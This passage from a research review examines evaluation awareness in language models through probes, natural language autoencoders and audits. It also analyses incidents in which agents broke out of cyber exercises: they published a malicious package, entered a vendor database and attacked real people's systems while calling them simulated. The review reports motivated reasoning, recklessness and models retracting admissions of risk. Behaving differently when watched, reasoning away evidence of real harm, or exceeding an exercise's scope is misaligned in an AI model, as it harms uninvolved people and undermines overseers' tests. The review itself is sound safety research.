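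Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and context separately. Devbunova trained an ordinary probe on benchmark questions and real user requests of matched length, and a second probe on those prompts plus casually worded test material and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

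| Prompts | Context | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned the layout of a benchmark question. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect, so style was not the cause. The same pattern appeared at every layer Devbunova tried.

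Paired training removed most of the errors on rewritten requests, but this may be weaker evidence than Devbunova suggests that the second probe learned the underlying context. The casual test material is the first line of each conversation in the dialogue benchmark, which need not contain any sign of a test. A probe that classifies all of these lines correctly has probably learned to recognise the dataset. Another language model wrote all the reformatted user requests, so its style may also have helped the probe classify them as deployment.

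Neither of these probes classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, as a test. Nguyen and colleagues had found that most of their deception tests looked test-like. The models, probes and prompts all differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to conclude that models generally represent safety tests as tests.

Very small cues can also produce high scores. On one reasoning benchmark in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted, with an AUROC of 0.973, whether the model signalled that it had recognised a test. Any probe that detected the opening word would have scored well on that benchmark.

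Artificiality is a subtler confound, because researchers invent most safety scenarios, while deployment prompts come from people who want something done. A probe trained on this contrast may detect whether a situation is contrived rather than whether it is a test. Such a probe could still help make tests more realistic, one of the uses Nguyen and colleagues propose. It would be less useful for an agent on a real system, because real tasks can look contrived and tests can reuse real work.

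### The case for a real signal

In one reply to the format objection, Heidari and colleagues argue that their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic, so the direction is unlikely to consist mostly of surface features. But they scored the probe on WildChat and MASK prompts, which they acknowledge differ in all three, and a direction built from matched pairs can still correlate with those differences.

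Nayan and colleagues point to their rewording experiment, in which probes kept working while the models' own answers fell below chance. They trained the probes on the original SAD prompts and tested them on reworded versions of prompts the probes had not seen, so the probes did not depend on exact wording. But rewording preserves a prompt's subject matter, which may differ between SAD's testing and deployment prompts. When the researchers transplanted formats between the two contexts, they tested only the models' answers, which were poor, and not the probes. They also looked for interpretable components in the probe direction of a small Gemma model. No single component matched the direction well, and many of those that differed most between the two contexts represented formatting.

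The June 2026 LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* has the cleanest design that holds format constant. It uses questions in both benchmark and natural formats, and pairs two versions of each question that differ only in a short phrase indicating a test or real use. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe at layer 8 reached an AUROC of 0.910 on phrases it had not seen, compared with about 0.64 for baselines that used random directions, prompt length or format.

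This is good evidence that the model encodes a stated context separately from format, but it does not show that the model infers the context when nobody states it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* suggests this difference matters. In its experiments on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, removing the text that gave the behaviour away lowered probe AUROC by between 8 and 38 points. A sandbagging probe that scored 0.89 on unfiltered text scored only 0.51 on models trained not to mention what they were doing.

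In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models that had learned to write a particular style of Python code more often in evaluation-like contexts. Probes trained only on non-coding prompts still predicted the context from the models' answers to coding tasks, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. A probe that had learned only the layout of its training prompts should not have transferred so well. However, training had taught the models to behave differently in the two contexts, which may have strengthened the signal.

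All the labels discussed so far record a prompt's content or source, not whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to fill this gap by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. When they told the model that it was being evaluated, the rate of the symbol on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where they tried this.

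They then tested whether ten probes could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets and was indistinguishable from chance on two of them. The direction built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 0.485. It had separated datasets reasonably well in other models, but here it could not predict which prompts the model itself would treat as tests.

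The failure is inconclusive, partly because the researchers built the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may have shifted. The symbol also tracked the cues of exam-style questions much better than it tracked suspicion about the purpose of a request, so it captures only part of what people mean by evaluation awareness. Even so, this study comes closer than the others to measuring what the model recognised, and its probe scores are among the lowest.

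### Choosing the layer and reading the sign

Nguyen and colleagues used SAD both to choose their layers and threshold and to measure AUROC. Most later studies also pick the best layer using the same data they score it on. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. With 200 prompts of each kind, the best of 80 independent scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.57 even if all of them were pure noise. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and it cannot explain a score of 0.8. The inflation could still affect comparisons between models, because larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

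A worse problem is choosing a layer where the probe has learned particular wordings instead of the difference between testing and deployment. In the LessWrong experiment, layer 24 had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out questions with familiar phrases, but only 0.635 on new phrases, no better than the baselines. Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored between 0.865 and 0.910 on the new phrases. Selecting the layer by its score on familiar phrases would have meant choosing a probe that recognised wordings. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a safer procedure for a different kind of probe, choosing the layer on validation data kept separate from the training set and then scoring the test data once.

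The sign of a score can also mislead, since a higher score does not necessarily mean "more test-like". Manek points out that the standard method builds v from activations at the answer letter but scores a prompt by averaging over all its tokens. That average may shift in the opposite direction from the activations at the answer letter. Manek uses AUROC only to measure how well the two groups separate and does not interpret high or low scores.

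This seems to have happened in the original study. Nguyen and colleagues define v as test minus deployment, so tests should score higher, yet their test-like prompts have mostly negative scores and fall below the threshold. Reversing the sign gives a usable classifier, just as it turns an AUROC of 0.18 into 0.82. But the need to reverse it weakens the interpretation. If the direction for "yes, I am being tested" points away from actual test prompts, the probe has probably found something that correlates with the difference between the datasets, and calling it awareness requires more evidence.

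Heidari and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using the last token for both steps, with deployment as the positive direction. Even so, some layers of the Olmo models scored below chance. In Nemotron, their largest model, the last token separated the prompts well only in the earliest layers, while averaging over tokens also showed a separation in the middle layers. A negative result at one token position is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

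### From single prompts to agents

No published study appears to have trained a probe on agent transcripts labelled as sandbox or production. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that separating benchmark entries from user queries "merely scratches the surface" of the problem, and that they were more worried about long coding tasks.

Probes do work on agent transcripts for other purposes. *Agent Safety From Within* used them to identify harmful runs across six benchmarks, and they were more reliable than separate models that checked the text for signs of harm. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that probes could detect whether the program an agent was editing was correct, and could predict the outcome of some edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

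*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) comes closer to the boundary question. In its experiments, agents received either correct or corrupted tool results, and the analysis included only runs in which the agent accepted what it received. A probe read the activation just after the first result, before the agent continued. For one of the three models, the probe separated correct from corrupted results with a score of 0.997, even though the agents had used the corrupted values. The probe may have detected visible oddities in the corrupted output, and the experiments don't show that the model represented the output as false. Still, an agent could plausibly fail at a boundary in a similar way, by encoding a sign of trouble and continuing anyway.

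Existing test-or-deployment probes may transfer poorly to such runs. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to produce a symbol when it is being evaluated, but it did so in only 6.3% of cases on one agent benchmark and 0.4% on another, even when told that it was being evaluated. The researchers attribute this to tool-use formats that differ from the model's training prompts. A probe trained on chat prompts could fail for the same reason.

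Averaging the probe's score over tokens also makes little sense for an agent. If a decisive clue arrives nine tenths of the way through a run, nine tenths of the averaged tokens precede it. Applying the probe to one token after each tool result would avoid this and show when the score changes, but researchers would have to check that a score means the same thing at step 400 as at step 4.

Suitable data would vary the environment while keeping the task constant. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* already has pairs like this, but it measured awareness by asking models. Probing activations on those pairs would remove much of the format confound for the boundary between testing and deployment. The boundary between simulated and real effects would need other pairs, such as the same command run on a live server and on a faithful copy. Some prompts would have to describe the server wrongly,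 because otherwise a probe could score perfectly by detecting only what the prompt says about the server.

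## Reading awareness that a model does not state

A linear probe can detect only the distinction it was trained on, so researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders and the template lens connect activations to words. This helps researchers study how a model interprets its situation when the model writes nothing about it and nobody has prepared the right labels.

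### From an activation to a description and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that translate an activation into English and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The first of the pair, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the same model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. During training, the verbaliser receives more reward the closer this estimate is to the original, while the reconstructor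 learns to estimate activations more accurately from the descriptions.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), each squared error is 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The Claude NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

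### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In the example above, the verbaliser could write "wedding" for the first activation and "harbour" for the second. If the reconstructor learned the same code, the FVE would be 1, even though neither activation had anything to do with weddings or harbours.

To discourage private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs did drift into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

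The researchers then checked the finished descriptions for a code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but the FVE fell only slightly. Compressing a description into two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected, because it removes information.

Invented details are a bigger problem. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description and compared them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were accurate more often than names and quotations.

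Two further checks helped separate true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading NLA output for themes that recur across several tokens.

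All of these checks concern claims about the text in front of the model. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" has no original text to compare it with. The verbaliser is a copy of a model that can recognise tests, so given an activation that encodes only "an engineer, an affair and a threat of shutdown", it could itself infer that this sounds like a safety test and write that down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains. Linear probes are much less able to make such inferences.

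Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour gives better evidence. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA description at the end of that line pointed to "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model used. However, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not work on Opus 4.6.

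In an experiment more closely related to tests, the prompt asked for an odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions included both the reward and a suspicion that this was an alignment evaluation. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and steering the model with the difference, made odd answers much more common. This supports the part of the descriptions about the reward. The researchers did not edit the part about an evaluation, so it remains untested. The model's behaviour on this prompt was also fragile before any steering.

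### The template lens

The template lens is a simpler method that produces no text. A researcher chooses a word, such as "simulated", and gathers many passages that contain it. The template is the average of the model's activations just before the word. The researcher scores other activations by how closely they resemble the template.

Suppose the template for "simulated" is (0.6, 0.8), the template for "real" is (0.8, 0.6), and an agent's activation after a tool result is (0, 1). The activation has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the "simulated" template and 0.6 with the "real" template, so it more closely resembles the model's activation just before it writes "simulated".

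This method cannot produce made-up details, and it doesn't require prompts labelled as tests or real use. But a high score could mean that the model represents its environment as simulated, that it is about to write that the environment is *not* simulated, or just that the task is about flight simulators. Comparing scores for opposite words, and for the same words in transcripts where the answer is known, would rule out some of these explanations. The researcher also has to choose which words to score, so the lens is more useful for checking an existing suspicion than for discovering something unexpected.

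### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and nothing in its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. But an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

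Because nobody can compare such a reading with the model's true belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed in situations where the belief should have changed. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grader look for direct references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found one in any description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

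They applied this to seven alignment tests, nine capability tests and several collections of real use, including ordinary conversations, internal coding sessions, and traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful. The flagged traffic is a harder comparison because it resembles the content of safety tests. Two of 50 coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as the background rate and looked for tests with a rate above 5%. Ten of the 16 tests met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model never stated that it was being tested. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

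The 4% background rate comes from two cases in 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test just above 5% might not differ from real use at all. The rule for counting transcripts also magnifies small differences. If one description in a thousand were wrongly positive, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware. If one token in a hundred carried a real sign of awareness, about 40% would. The researchers therefore use the rates to compare conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of the time the model believes it is in a test.

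The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. A sample of fifty tokens can miss a remark about testing, which may take up only one sentence in a response of thousands of tokens. Sampling explains only part of the gap, though, because even tokens right next to such remarks had descriptions with no sign of awareness.

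Some of the positive descriptions are weaker evidence of test awareness than they seem. Those for capability tests include "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions) and "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise the style of a famous benchmark without concluding that anybody is testing it. Devbunova found a similar format problem with probes.

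Two controls address part of the difficulty. In the first, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted help identifying a compound they had just made in the lab. NLA-measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within noise. In the second control, the researchers took six tests and added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

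Neither control fully rules out that the verbaliser is drawing its own conclusions. A more realistic prompt gives the verbaliser, as well as the model, less to be suspicious about. Adding a direction shows that the NLA can read that direction once it is present, but doesn't show that the model had produced it unaided. The results make unstated awareness likely in Opus 4.6, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is.

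The simplest alternative to NLAs is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a model that is asked might put together clues it had not combined at the time, and might not answer honestly. For long agent runs, however, the computation NLAs require is a serious obstacle. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Using NLAs on a run that lasts for hours therefore means choosing which moments to read.

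### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has started to report internal evidence of evaluation awareness in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary on the hugobowne GitHub site, reports that about 29% of transcripts in the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview showed such awareness. Of individual turns, 6.5% had only internal signs of it, 0.8% had only a statement by the model, and 0.3% had both.

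Most of the awareness was therefore unstated. But the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and in nearly three quarters of those (0.8% of all turns) the internal readings found no sign of awareness. Either the tools missed many cases of awareness, or some of the statements reflected little of it. The second explanation has some support. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6. According to the same summary, Anthropic attributes this more to additional refusals and a change in their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

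Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a fuller audit of this kind. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated set of behavioural tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the card's definitions, which amount to the following:

| Score | Meaning |
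|---|---|
| 1 | The readings contain no sign of the state |
| 2 to 5 | The evidence is weak, or the state has no connection to anything the model does |
| 6 to 10 | The readings connect the state to a concrete choice or action |

The state in question is that the model privately believes it is being tested and that this belief influences a decision that matters. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

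The published 43% leaves out transcripts in the 2 to 5 band, which covers both those where Mythos 5.2 clearly recognised the test but ignored the fact and those where the evidence is merely weak. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the model knew it was being tested. One of cheema's complaints is that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make it surprisingly unclear how common awareness is. Publishing the whole distribution of scores would help, but separate scores for awareness and influence would be better, since the present scale combines them.

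The other complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A score of 6 requires a link between awareness and a choice, but the choice could be to refuse something harmful, to refuse something harmless, or to add a sentence of caution. The judge also infers this link from readings of a single run, not from an intervention.

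### Awareness can change behaviour in either direction

Outside evidence suggests that the direction of the effect is hard to guess. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

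This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had produced the most revealing change in earlier experiments. The result still suggests that a benchmark made of traps could overstate a model's honesty, if the model is more honest when it recognises a trap. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark of planted temptations, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

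*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success rates did shift substantially when the agents were told what the evaluation was for, and the correct objective and an incorrect one shifted them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

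A single score for "treats the situation as a test" would not show what an agent believes the test measures. Two agents could be equally sure that they were being tested but behave quite differently when they reached a restriction, because one believed the test measured caution and the other believed it measured persistence.

### Why 96% and 43% measure different things

The UK AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute presents its recent testing as evidence that agents are becoming harder to oversee. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that oversight depends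 on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

The 96% figure is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because considering a possibility is a much weaker criterion than acting on it. A model that briefly wonders whether it is in a test, decides that it probably isn't and carries on has considered the possibility, but it should score below 6 in Anthropic's audit. The two organisations also used different scenarios, and the institute had an earlier version of the model. For these reasons, the difference between the figures does not show that the model was aware but unaffected in 53% of cases.

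Both figures come only from tests, so neither shows how well the model can distinguish tests from real use. If it considered the possibility of being tested in 96% of tests and 5% of real tasks, it would be very good at telling them apart. If the rate were 96% in real tasks too, it would have no such ability and would usually consider this possibility when working on live systems. The second case is more worrying for environment boundaries, because several Claude models have already treated real companies' machines as part of an exercise.

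A rate as high as 96% also makes the effect of awareness harder to measure. It leaves only four cases in a hundred in which the model did not consider the possibility, and those might differ from the rest in other ways, so researchers have to change the awareness themselves to learn what it does.

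## Simulated or real: what agents concluded when a test reached the live internet

After its models attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic reran the models from points within the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and read their activations. This makes the incidents unusually informative about how an agent comes to treat a real environment as simulated.

### Two runs that left the test

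Capture-the-flag exercises measure how well a model can break into computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, the "flag", from a target machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the environments were left connected to the internet, although the prompts ruled this out, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built them. The prompts did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

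Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action. About forty actions later, it committed to publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and waiting for the fictional company to install it. Getting a PyPI account took most of the next 1,300 actions. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

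The other run involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, mid-task. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated organisation. More than 450 actions after it began working on the neighbouring machines, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

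In two further incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems without calling them simulated. The models were mistaken about what the exercise covered.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said the models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable, given the prompt. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train a model to behave as its developers intend. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three it had examined, had stopped on its own.

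By the end of August, Anthropic had listed motivated reasoning among the causes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, replaced the July explanation with two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

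Anthropic based its July explanation on a quick reading of the models' chain of thought, because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. That reasoning does contain the statements Anthropic reported. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the certificates and because the systems showed the year as 2026. To find out whether this evidence had led the model to its conclusion, Anthropic had to vary the evidence and the context. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

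### How Mythos 5 read its evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet at all. It showed each tool output from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly described a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1%. In 72% of cases it described the result as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. (Three of the transcript's nearly 1,900 actions would be about 0.2%, so the percentages presumably cover a subset of around 270.)

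The gap alone does not prove bias, because the copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access and so had less reason to assume a simulation. The two measurements also differ because the copies had to answer a question that the original model did not have to address.

As evidence mounted that the internet was real, Mythos 5 concluded that the simulation was more elaborate than it had thought. After finding several real domain names, it wrote that it was in a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When the vendors' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan included searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be unusual in a capture-the-flag exercise.

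Anthropic next paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this changed a great deal over the run:

| Part of the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the plan (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
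| From there to the first compaction (about action 870) | About 5% to 25% |
| Between the two compactions, including publication of the package | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction (about action 1690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

The model therefore acknowledged possible harm most often just after choosing the harmful plan, and almost never while carrying it out. The jumps at the compactions show that the model's later conclusions depend on how the new summary describes the situation.

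The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these runs, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's summaries called the project's maintainer a "persona" and described parts of the real internet as simulated. Such summaries can present a guess from early in a run back to the agent as an established fact.

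They also tested whether new evidence could explain the drift towards "simulated". They restarted the attack 25 times from an edited summary, with another model inventing the tool results, and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one. Mythos 5's answers had therefore moved against the evidence, which is hard to explain if the model was merely slow to give up an initial assumption.

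Anthropic's attempts to catch Mythos 5 in a contradiction are less convincing. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took the concession back and asserted that there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or reduced what it was doing. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, and called the first figure "a lazy hedge". Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model held one belief throughout, but it might have had no settled estimate and produced each number to fit the question.

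### Changing the evidence in front of it

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to attack. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points before any serious harm. At action 58 the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the malicious package. The investigators edited or inserted tool output to include signs of either a real system, such as certificate details, or a simulated one. They then let the model continue for five turns and compared the results with unedited reruns.

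| Measure | Unedited | Signs of a real system | Signs of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the target might be real (action 67) | About 11% | About 88% | Almost never |
| Acted outside the sandbox (action 67) | About 45% | About 45% | About 45% |
| Acknowledged real-world impact when asked (both points) | 10% | 17% | 3% |

At action 58, the rate of acting outside the sandbox ranged from about 74% to 89%, again with no significant effect of the evidence. The rate at action 67 could have risen or fallen substantially, so a ceiling or floor effect alone does not explain the lack of change there. In one rerun, the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

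Mythos 5's steady behaviour may not show indifference to whether its targets were real. The edits made it write that a target *might* be real, but this is a small concession, and its overall conclusion may have changed very little. When the investigators asked about real-world impact, only 17% of answers after the edits acknowledged any, compared with 10% without them, and the error bars overlap (last row of the table). If the conclusion barely changed, we would expect steady behaviour even from a model that cared.

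A stronger edit separates these explanations. The investigators added one line to the tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. An agent indifferent to the boundary would have had no reason to do so. The distinction between real and simulated did affect the model's behavior, but only once the tool output explicitly said that the host was real.

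Some evidence suggests that the model was indifferent to whether a system was real when the stakes were lower. In five places in the original run, it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. Anthropic points out that none of these remarks came while the model was considering a harmful action.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested stronger written evidence. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model resume its work or asked it about the situation. With about four added facts, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every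 run when allowed to resume, counting preparation as well as execution.

The 16 facts may have had less effect than Anthropic's single line partly because of where they were placed. The edited summary still included submitting the malicious code in a ranked list of next steps, so the model's notes contradicted each other, and it followed the list. Anthropic's line appeared as a new result immediately before the decision. Reminders about scope also lost much of their effect within a few turns. Adding a section that ordered the model not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so the summary could restrain the model if the instruction was explicit.

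Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### Reasons that support only one conclusion

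Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which the researchers considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude-based coding assistants, supposedly planted as bait by the exercise's designers, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another reason, in 34% of answers, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. Occasionally the model cited its own posts on the project's page as evidence.

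Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of the justifications supported the conclusion that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, and the researchers compiled their list from reasons they had noticed in the answers, so they could easily have overlooked bad arguments for the true conclusion. An independent grader who did not know whether the maintainer was real could check this by rating arguments for both conclusions. The drift against the evidence does not have this problem, and it supports the same interpretation.

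### What the activations added

Anthropic then looked for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In sentences where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, without any hedging, the template lens registered words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched controls.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) provided similar tentative evidence. The model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA's description was that a real one had loaded.

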